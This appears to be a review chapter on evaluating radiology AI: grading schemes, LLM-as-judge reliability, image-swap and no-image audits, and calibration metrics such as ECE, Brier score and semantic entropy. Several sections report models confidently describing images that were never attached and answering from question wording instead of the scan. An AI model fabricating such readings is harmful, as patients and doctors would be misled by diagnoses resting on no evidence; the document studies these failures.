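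It is often debatable whether an answer is half right. One case in RadM-Bench shows hereditary angioedema of the small bowel, which is swelling caused by an inherited lack of a particular protein. If a model answered "angioedema of the small bowel", a strict marker would give it nothing, a RadLE marker would probably give it half a point, and Wu and colleagues would give it 2 out of 3. Their scale awards 1 point for the type of disease, 2 if the answer also gives either the location or the cause, and 3 if it gives both.

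Datta and colleagues set grading rules in advance and had radiologists settle doubtful cases together, but they concede that some subjectivity remains. Before the full grading began, two radiologists independently graded 50 RadM-Bench cases, with a kappa of 0.78. This is good agreement, but not high enough to make small differences between models reliable.

Grading a ranked list requires a further rule. Wu and colleagues asked for five diagnoses and multiplied the points for each by a weight, from 1.0 for first place down to 0.2 for fifth. The score is the highest product. A complete diagnosis in third place earns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, while a vague one in first place earns 1 × 1.0 = 1. The other four diagnoses don't affect the score, however wrong they are.

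Wu and colleagues also report "top-5 accuracy", which counts a case as solved if any of the five diagnoses earns at least one point. Just "angioedema" in fifth place would count, although it earns 0.2 out of 3 on the main scale. Anyone comparing accuracy figures between benchmarks has to check how each one defines accuracy.

### Marking by software

Expert marking is too slow for a benchmark with thousands of questions. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade with software, which only has to find the chosen letter, but models sometimes don't follow the requested format. In such cases, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract the choice and counted the answer as wrong if the extraction failed.

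String matching, which compares the text of two answers, works badly for open questions. If the reference is "cardiomegaly", it marks "enlarged heart" wrong. Software that grades whole reports by counting shared words has the same problem, and it can also score a wrong report highly, because "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" differ by only one word. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard for chest X-ray reports, uses eight metrics.

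Newer metrics compare meaning, but their scores can be hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues rescaled one such metric so that an irrelevant report scores 0 and the best model in the test scores 1, even if all of that model's reports are poor.

Many researchers now use a language model as the judge. It receives the question, the reference answer and the answer to be marked, and decides whether the two answers match. Butsanets and colleagues had people check 380 of their judge's decisions and found 90.6% agreement, with a kappa of 0.72.

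An error rate of 9.4% matters most when scores are low. If the judge is wrong equally often about correct and incorrect answers, a model with a true accuracy of 15% would score about 22% (0.15 × 90.6% + 0.85 × 9.4%), because it gives far more wrong answers that could be accepted by mistake than correct answers that could be rejected. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would still score 50%. Such errors make weak models look better and shrink the differences between models.

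Agreement between LLM judges and experts also varies widely between studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that compared the two and finds agreement between 66% and 96%, with a median of 83%. In one of these studies, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so reporting only the first figure would make the judge look far more reliable than it was.

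Strong models aren't necessarily good judges. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models on five sets of clinical cases, and none matched the agreement between physicians on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, physicians agreed with each other 67% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them 68% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 did so only 28 to 30% of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that judges may also favour their own answers, which is a problem when a model grades itself.

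### Grading whole reports with RadMatch

Some findings in a radiology report matter much more than others. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) grades AI-written reports in three steps. A language model first breaks the radiologist's report and the AI's report into single findings and rates each as critical, urgent, notable or routine. It then pairs the findings that concern the same thing. Finally, the language model and a set of fixed rules grade the differences. The main result is the number of significant errors, which excludes errors on routine findings.

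Suppose a doctor orders a scan to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The radiologist reports no embolism but some fluid in the lung tissue. The AI's report doesn't mention embolism, states that there is no fluid, and includes a pneumonia that the radiologist didn't report. RadMatch counts all three as significant errors, including the omission of "no pulmonary embolism", because that was the answer to the doctor's question. RadMatch wouldn't count it if the AI also described ordinary wear of the spine as "worsening" instead of "stable".

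Corbière and colleagues checked the counts against radiologists' counts using Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the reports. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. On 200 chest X-ray reports, RadMatch's agreement with radiologists was 0.79, close to the 0.81 between radiologists.

On 300 CT reports, RadMatch's agreement with radiologists on significant errors was 0.45, compared with 0.40 between radiologists. This is expert-level only because the radiologists agreed so little about which errors matter. For the total number of errors, agreement was much higher between radiologists (0.69) than between RadMatch and radiologists (0.53).

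A judge can also rank reports well but count their errors badly. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that judges had particular trouble counting errors when a report left out several findings. Corbière and colleagues therefore asked three radiologists to review RadMatch's individual decisions on 60 studies. The radiologists confirmed 93.6% of the errors, but of the 100 that RadMatch had rated significant, they agreed with the rating for only 75. They saw each decision before giving their own opinion, so the true agreement may be somewhat lower.

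The choice of judge made little difference, except that the small MedGemma 1.5 did very poorly. Asking the same judge for the number of significant errors in one step produced counts that agreed with radiologists about as well as those from RadMatch's three-step procedure. The main advantage of RadMatch is that a radiologist can look up every error it counted.

RadMatch also provides a baseline for reports, a fixed template that describes everything as normal, which Corbière and colleagues used for every patient. On chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the template made 2.53 significant errors per report, compared with 2.08 for the best model. On CT, they compared 13 models with such a template across four datasets, and the model made significantly more errors than the template in 38 of 41 comparisons. Some of the models' apparent errors may be real findings that the radiologist left out, but Corbière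 and colleagues calculate that, for any model to match the template on two of the datasets, at least 43% of its unsupported claims would have to be real findings.

### Why researchers repeat the test

A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same scan and prompt can produce different diagnoses. Gemini 3.0 Pro's three API runs on RadLE earned 29.5, 26 and 30 points out of 50, so a single run could have given a score of 52% or 60%. Zhou and colleagues averaged five runs, and Datta and colleagues had different people run each model three times for the first version of RadLE.

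They measured consistency with weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation (ICC). Weighted kappa compares two runs and, unlike ordinary kappa, penalises large differences more than small ones. With the quadratic weights they used, a change from 0 to 1 point counts four times as much as a change from 0 to 0.5. The ICC covers all three runs and is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between cases rather than between runs.

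| Model | Mean weighted kappa | ICC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.76) |
| o3 | 0.61 | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.74) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.54 (0.37 to 0.68) |
| Grok-4 | 0.41 | 0.41 (0.24 to 0.59) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.01 | about 0 (−0.15 to 0.17) |

Claude's kappa on RadLE is misleading. Datta and colleagues call the model's reproducibility poor, but the kappa shows little more than that Claude was consistently wrong. Claude scored 1%, or about half a point per run, so nearly all its marks were zeros. Suppose it earned half a point on one case in the first run and half a point on a different case in the second. The two runs would have the same mark on 48 of 50 cases, yet kappa would be −0.02, because two runs with so many zeros would agree about that often by chance. *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*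 describes the same effect for GPT-4, which gave identical results in all three runs 84.2% of the time but had a kappa of −0.005.

GPT-5's agreement score of 0.64 has a different weakness, because Datta and colleagues compared the marks from each run rather than the diagnoses. If GPT-5 called a tumour an abscess in one run and a cyst in the next, both answers earned zero and counted as agreement.

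Consistency also depends on the type of image. In *Prompt Configurations for Multimodal Large Language Models in Diagnosing and Staging Osteonecrosis*, ChatGPT graded the severity of bone death in the hip twice from single images. The ICC between the two rounds of grading was 0.76 for radiographs but 0.38 for MRI.

Consistent answers are not necessarily good ones. In *AI-Based Spatial Burn Assessment with MLLMs*, researchers showed Claude Fable 5 only an outline map of each burn and asked it five times which part of the body was burned. It gave the same answer all five times for 77.8% of the images, but did no better overall than a trivial rule that ignores the image.

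## Why accuracy alone misleads

Trivial rules can achieve high accuracy in radiology. Suppose 1,000 people have a chest X-ray and 50 of them have a collapsed lung. A model that always answers "no" is right about the 950 people without one, so its accuracy is 95%, although it has missed every patient who needed treatment.

Models that detect some disease can also make very different kinds of errors at the same accuracy. Models A and B below each make 50 errors, but A mostly misses collapsed lungs, while B mostly raises false alarms.

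| | Always "no" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 10 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 20% | 96% |
| Specificity | 100% | 98.9% | 94.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 59.5% | 95.5% |

An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a false alarm usually means a radiologist has to take a second look, so almost any emergency department would prefer Model B. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference in harm because it counts both errors equally.

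The last row separates the models much better:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

A model that gives everyone the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however common the disease is. But in this example there are 19 healthy people for every collapsed lung, so one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 19 false alarms. That weighting may be reasonable for a collapsed lung and far too much for an old, healed rib fracture. A hospital that knows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can weight the errors by that number instead. If a miss is ten times as bad, Model A's 40 misses and 10 false alarms give a weighted error total of 40 × 10 + 10 = 410, while Model B's 2 misses and 48 false alarms give 2 × 10 + 48 = 68.

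RadLE doesn't weight errors by harm either, so missing tuberculosis would cost a model no more than missing a Segond fracture.

### An audit of eight chest X-ray systems

A model can also get a respectable score while ignoring the X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston archive. Most have the form "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" In one group of 1,400, the right answer is "yes" to 650 questions and "no" to 750. In a second group of 452, the finding is always present, and a radiologist has marked it with a box. The remaining 696 questions ask whether a sentence from a report fits the X-ray, and 576 of these sentences contain a deliberate error.

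Five VLMs received the question and the X-ray. Two language models received only the question, to show how many points a model can score from the wording alone. The eighth system, RAD-DINO, received only the X-ray. It combines a vision encoder with a simple classifier for each finding.

The main experiment kept the question and changed the X-ray. Suppose a model correctly answers that a patient has pneumonia. In the opposite-label swap, the researchers replaced the X-ray with one from a patient without pneumonia, so the model should change its answer. In the same-label swap, they used an X-ray from another patient with pneumonia, so the answer should stay the same. Some models change their answers whenever the image changes, for no good reason, and the measure of image use corrects for that:

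image use = share of correct answers changed by the opposite-label swap − share changed by the same-label swap

A perfect reader would score 100, and a system that gives the same answer for every image scores 0.

| System | Accuracy | Changed by opposite-label swap | Changed by same-label swap | Image use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2% | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
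| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B (text only) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (text only) | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

RAD-DINO can't process sentences, so its accuracy covers only the 1,852 questions about findings. The last column sometimes differs slightly from the subtraction because it includes only cases that a system answered under both swaps.

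LLaVA-Med, a VLM built for medicine, and Mistral have nearly the same accuracy but make very different errors. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, so it gives every healthy patient a false alarm. Mistral answered "yes" to only 8.4% of the questions about findings and misses most disease. Its answers also changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed. MedGemma 27B was more accurate than both, even though it was given no X-rays.

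The other three VLMs and RAD-DINO did use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite correct answer. They didn't necessarily ignore the X-ray half the time, because a model that processes both images but can't detect the difference will also keep its answer, and some of the labels are wrong. The swap can also overstate a model's ability. A patient with a collapsed lung may have a chest drain, and a model that responds to the drain counts as using the image even if it can't recognise the collapse.

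Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the marked region with a black rectangle. The three VLMs that used the image changed 17.5 to 33.5% of their correct answers, compared with 3 to 10% when a rectangle of the same size covered a corner of the image. The marked region therefore affected their answers, but most correct answers stayed the same. On 100 of these X-rays, two radiologists also kept most of their correct answers. One changed 38% and the other 13%, with the three VLMs in between. Many answers stayed the same partly because the boxes marking the regions are imprecise. Two radiologists checked 120 of the boxes and judged only 58 and 47, respectively, to be accurate.

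Removing the X-ray was less informative. When the researchers substituted a photograph of a cat, every answer the three VLMs gave to a question about a finding was "no". Gemma usually declined to answer, most often with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". A model that defaults to "no" will score well without images if most patients in the test are healthy and badly if most are sick. The drop in accuracy therefore depends partly on the model's default answer and the mix of healthy and sick patients.

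The eight systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from Stanford's CheXpert archive. But Lotfinia and colleagues tested only open models, not GPT, Gemini or Claude, and the VLMs processed the X-rays at only 224 by 224 pixels.

### Exams without the images

For these general-purpose models, most of the evidence comes from controls that withhold the images from exam and quiz questions. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) removed the images from questions published by the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi et al., 2025) used a blank placeholder in place of the images in 60 questions from an Italian state exam for doctors. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) used 171 image questions from the Spanish residency exam, and *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026)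 audited 7,706 questions from six sets. These tests aren't limited to radiology, and many of the questions include a patient history.

| Test | Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Gu and colleagues, *JAMA* | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Felizzi and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Felizzi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |
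| Felizzi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| Felizzi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |
| *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* | Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Average of 13 open-model set-ups | 62.6% | 54.0% |

Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's large drop as the strongest evidence that a model depends on the image. But they also report that the drop was largely due to GPT-4o refusing to answer. Refusing is the right response to a blank image, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o made better use of the real images.

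A small drop in accuracy is also ambiguous. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing exams, counts the questions that a model gets right only with the image and those it gets right only without it. For the medical model Hulu-Med 4B, these shares were 8.3% and 8.0%, so the images changed many answers but improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. On the Spanish exam, Gemma scored 67.3% with an image from a different question, almost the same as with the right one.

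Models often don't mention that an image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images that they never attached. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the nonexistent image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and reported no acute abnormality. When asked 200 times about each of five types of missing medical image, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis. If an upload fails, a patient could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis based on no image. The chat apps noticed missing images more often than the APIs did, but not when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

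When Asadi and colleagues ran six benchmarks without the images, four models kept on average 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. This figure exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, had only yes-or-no questions in the version they used, so a model that scored 70% with the images and 50% by guessing at random without them would have kept 71% of its accuracy.

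A small language model that can't process images outscored all the leading VLMs on ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It was trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers, then tested on unseen questions. The result shows that a model can get the top score on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray. It doesn't show that the leading VLMs also answer without using the images, because they had no such special training.

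Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, this left 514 of 2,000 questions, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. Luck explains some of the deletions, because if three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The filter also keeps the questions on which the text misled all three models, so scores on the remaining questions are probably too low. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute.

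Better test design can prevent much of the problem. Models without the images scored only 2 to 10% on the open questions written by Butsanets and colleagues, compared with 11.5 to 33% on two older benchmarks. Shortcuts were even harder to use on the first RadLE, which gave every case the same prompt and no patient history. A model without the image couldn't have told the cases apart, so at best it could have given the most common diagnosis for all 50. GPT-5's score of 30% is low, but unless the cases had leaked, nearly all of its correct answers must have come from the images.

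### Why training allows it

In training, a VLM receives an image and a question and learns to give the right answer a high probability. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show how little this procedure may penalise a model for ignoring the image. The penalty equals the information that the image adds once the model knows the question:

penalty = uncertainty about the answer given the question − uncertainty given the question and the image

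Suppose the image always determines the answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely given only the question, a model that ignores the image loses 1 bit of information per question. If the answer to such questions is "yes" 90% of the time, the loss falls to 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is only 0.08. A model can then answer most questions correctly by learning what people usually ask about and what the answer usually is. Training sets also rarely include missing or wrong images, so models get little training in flagging them.

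Ahmed and colleagues added examples with blank or wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of these images that a model answered as if they were valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models also began to refuse some valid images. One model refused between 3.5% and 25% of them, depending on the random starting point of the training.

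### Prior knowledge as evidence

Doctors use some of these "shortcuts" every day. A radiologist who knows that a patient is a 60-year-old smoker with a cough will rightly think of lung cancer before looking at the scan. Wang and colleagues allow for this by calling a clue a shortcut only if it lets a model bypass the skill the question is supposed to test. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) similarly sorts 286 exam questions by the information needed to answer them. The text alone was enough for 5.2%, 45.8% required both text and image, and 49.0% depended mainly on the image.

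Felizzi and colleagues add that strong reasoning from text could help when an image is poor. A high score without images therefore isn't necessarily a flaw. It is a problem if the model's prior knowledge isn't actually medical, or if the model relies on that knowledge even when the image contradicts it.

Much of a model's accuracy can come from something other than medical skill. In the chest X-ray study, the text-only MedGemma answered "yes" to nearly everything and scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where every finding was present, 4.5 percentage points more than Gemma scored with the X-rays. On the 1,400 questions with a more even mix of present and absent findings, it scored 46.4%, while always answering "no" would have scored 53.6%. It also scored lower on CheXpert than always answering "no" would have. However, this model received no patient history, so it had little to reason from.

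Answer options can contain clues unrelated to the patient. Wang and colleagues found 306 questions in which the correct option was conspicuously longer or more specific than the others. When they evened out the options, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without the image, against 20% for guessing. After the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, it scored 20%. If GPT-5 had been relying on knowledge of which diseases are common, it should still have beaten guessing, so memorised questions, or habits in how examiners choose wrong options, explain the result better.

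Gu and colleagues tested whether models change their answers when the image changes. In 40 questions, they replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. It followed the new image far more often than it would by chance, so it clearly uses images, but less reliably than a doctor would want. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder.

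Zhou and colleagues digitally erased lesions from CT images and tested whether models noticed. OpenAI's o3 was right 19% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%, both worse than random guessing. On CT diagnosis, they scored 52% and 71%. The two tasks used different questions, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that these models can name a disease without finding the evidence for it.

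Relying on the history also creates a practical problem. The smoker's doctor already knows about the smoking and the cough, and ordered the scan to learn something new. If a model infers "probably cancer" from the request form and presents it as a reading of the scan, the doctor will count the smoking twice, once from the patient and once from the report. Hongye Zeng, a radiology AI researcher at UCLA, told Live Science that tests must ensure a model is "seeing" the disease rather than "reading" the clinical context (*AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*).

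### Lucky guesses and confident errors

Even when every answer comes from the image, accuracy can give a lucky guess the same credit as a confident diagnosis, as in the first RadLE. It also counts wrong answers the same whether the model expresses certainty or doubt. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 cases right. The first expresses complete certainty in every answer, while the second does so only for its 60 correct answers and calls the other 40 doubtful. Their accuracy is the same, but a radiologist using the second model would know which 40 cases to check.

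Real models are often closer to the first. In the chest X-ray study, models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* that when "none of the options is correct" replaced the right answer, models' accuracy collapsed but their uncertainty barely rose.

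## Measuring whether a model's confidence can be trusted

VLMs don't normally supply a confidence value with a diagnosis. Researchers have to ask the model for one, read it from the model's internal probabilities, or infer it by repeating the question. These methods can give very different values for the same answer.

### Where a confidence value comes from

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it to put a percentage after its diagnosis. This works with closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which people can use only through the company's apps or API. But the model generates "90%" the same way it generates the diagnosis, as a likely continuation of the text, so the number may not match how often such answers are right. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) warn in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (visual question answering) that the number may partly reflect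 how the model follows instructions. Radiologists express doubt with words such as "likely" and "may", which don't match the facts perfectly either, according to *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024).

A language model computes a probability for every candidate for the next token, or piece of text, and then picks one. If the question is "Does this CT show lung cancer?", researchers can look up the probability of "yes" when the model answers. This takes a single run, but they need access to the token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model has them, while users of a closed model depend on the company to release them. OpenAI did not release GPT-4's probabilities when Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) were running the experiments for *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but it did so later.

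Probabilities are harder to interpret for open answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a ten-token diagnosis with 95% on each token has a probability of only about 60%. Different wordings of a diagnosis also split the probability. If a model puts 50% on "lung cancer" and 40% on "bronchial carcinoma", it puts 90% on a malignant tumour, but its top answer has a probability of 50%.

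Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary. This works with closed models too. With multiple-choice questions, they only have to count letters, so if 16 of 20 answers are "B", the confidence in B is 80%. With open answers, they first have to group the answers by meaning.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to measure disagreement in meaning rather than wording. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, applied it to radiology images as follows:

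1. They asked the model the same question 15 times at a high "temperature", the setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer.
2. They had the same model compare the answers in pairs and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "Lung cancer" and "malignant tumour of the lung" would form one group. "Adenocarcinoma of the lung" would go into another, because it implies lung cancer but lung cancer doesn't imply adenocarcinoma.
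3. They calculated each group's share *p* of the 15 answers and added up the shares in this formula:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × log₁₀(*p*)

Suppose 9 of the 15 answers about the smoker's CT mean lung cancer, 4 mean tuberculosis and 2 mean a benign growth. The shares are 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, and the entropy is 0.13 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.40. The entropy would be 0 if all 15 answers meant the same thing and 1.18, the maximum, if they all meant different things.

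This is the "discrete" version, which only counts answers. The original version also weights them by their token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version worked about as well, so the method can also be used on closed models that don't provide token probabilities.

However, a model that answers "tuberculosis" 15 times has an entropy of 0 even if the patient has cancer. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one run to the next, and they write that it doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently.

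### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate measures of how good a model's confidence values are. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated model is right on about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Take a model that has answered 100 questions:

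| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, calculate the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight the gaps by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin × gap between confidence and accuracy)

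Here the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the upper bin and 0 in the lower one. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.18, on a scale where 0 is perfect.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

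Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score for the 100 answers, where lower is better, is (36 × 0.1² + 24 × 0.9² + 40 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.298. Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the 24 confident errors. The model would have scored better, at 0.25, by giving every answer 50% confidence, even though that gives no information about which answers are correct.

Discrimination is usually measured with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers lie above it. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

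AUROC = chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half

The example has 56 right and 44 wrong answers, which makes 2,464 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 36 × 20 = 720 pairs, and 1,264 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (720 + 632) / 2,464 = 0.55, barely better than the 0.50 expected by chance.

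Replacing every "90%" with "60%" lowers the ECE from 0.18 to 0, so the model is now perfectly calibrated. But the AUROC stays at 0.55 because the answers are still ranked in the same order, and a radiologist has no better idea which ones to check. The Brier score improves to 0.244, hardly better than the 0.246 from giving every answer a confidence of 56%, the overall accuracy.

A model can also separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gave 99% confidence to its 56 right answers and 98% to its 44 wrong ones, its AUROC would be 1, but its ECE would be about 0.43. Anyone who took the 98% literally would be badly misled, because all of those answers would be wrong.

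Byun and colleagues show that correcting a model's confidence scores can improve their calibration without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They asked open models for their confidence on open-ended questions about medical images, then corrected the numbers with Platt scaling, which uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a more realistic value. Average ECE for the mid-sized models fell from 0.419 to 0.042. AUROC did not change, because the curve keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. For InternVL3-8B, one of these models, it was 0.614 before and after.

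Fazla and colleagues recommend a method with good discrimination for deciding which answers a model should withhold, and one with good calibration for showing doctors how confident the model is.

### Why the bins matter

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how researchers group answers into confidence bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 60% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 30 are right. The model is less accurate when it is more confident. If the two groups fall in separate bins, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in each, so the ECE is 0.30. If they share one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is 0.

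Very narrow bins overstate calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer with 80% confidence and each answer has its own bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 for a right answer and 0.8 for a wrong one. Since 80% of the answers are right, the average gap is 0.32, when it should be 0.

Researchers commonly calculate expected calibration error (ECE) by grouping answers into ten confidence bins of equal width. Most of an overconfident model's answers fall in the top one or two bins, so the others may contain too few for a reliable estimate. Byun and colleagues therefore prefer bins that each hold the same number of answers. After Platt scaling, ECE was 0.100 with these bins and 0.042 with equal-width bins for the same answers. Because the choice of bins affects ECE, comparing values from different studies is risky, and small differences within a study may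 not mean much either.

### Stated confidence on ultrasound cases

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues) compared models' stated confidence with the agreement between their repeated answers. The study used 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine, each with five options and a brief history. All the cases included ultrasound, and some also had CT, MRI or radiographs. Four closed models answered every case 20 times and gave their confidence as a percentage each time.

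On the first attempt, Gemini 3 Pro got 74% right, GPT-5 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 49% and GPT-4o 44%. The table compares the confidence stated in that first answer, the share of the 20 answers that agreed with the majority, and a combination of the two.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, combined | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
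| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Gemini was the most accurate model, but its confidence percentages were the least informative. They separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as chance, while agreement between its answers worked fairly well. For Claude, the confidence stated in the first answer worked best. That may be luck, since averaging the stated confidence over repeated answers gave an AUROC of only 0.64.

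Han and colleagues favour the combined measure, which multiplies an option's share of the answers by the average confidence stated for it. If 15 of 20 answers are "B" with an average confidence of 80%, the combined measure is 0.75 × 80% = 60%. It had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, but the gain over agreement alone was only 0.01 to 0.05. Each AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.1 with 94 cases.

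Its lower ECE is less impressive than it looks. The measure multiplies two percentages, and the product can't be higher than either of them, so it lowers every confidence value, which would improve the ECE of almost any overconfident model. Han and colleagues also devised the measure after collecting the data and tested it on the same cases, so it still needs testing on new ones. They acknowledge that an ECE with ten bins may be unstable in such a small sample.

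Repeating a question adds time and expense. GPT-5 needed 71 seconds for one answer and about 29 minutes for 20 in succession. Han and colleagues think ten answers would be enough, and a hospital could generate them in parallel, but it would still have to pay for each one.

### Semantic entropy on radiology images

Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 on text questions, across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, averaged 0.69. They also tested a method that shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence score, which had an AUROC of 0.70.

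Wienholt and colleagues tested the discrete version on 706 pairs of images and questions. Of these, 500 came from VQA-Med 2019, a public set with images from the MedPix teaching atlas. Its questions are split evenly among the type of scan, the plane of the image, the organ and the abnormality. The other 206 pairs used single images from routine examinations, each with a diagnosis that four radiologists had agreed on. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered every question, and the researchers then discarded those with an entropy above 0.3.

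GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. For GPT-4.1 it rose from 54.8% to 68.3% on 499. (The paper gives 63.8% in places, but that appears to be a misprint, since its own counts yield 68.3%.)

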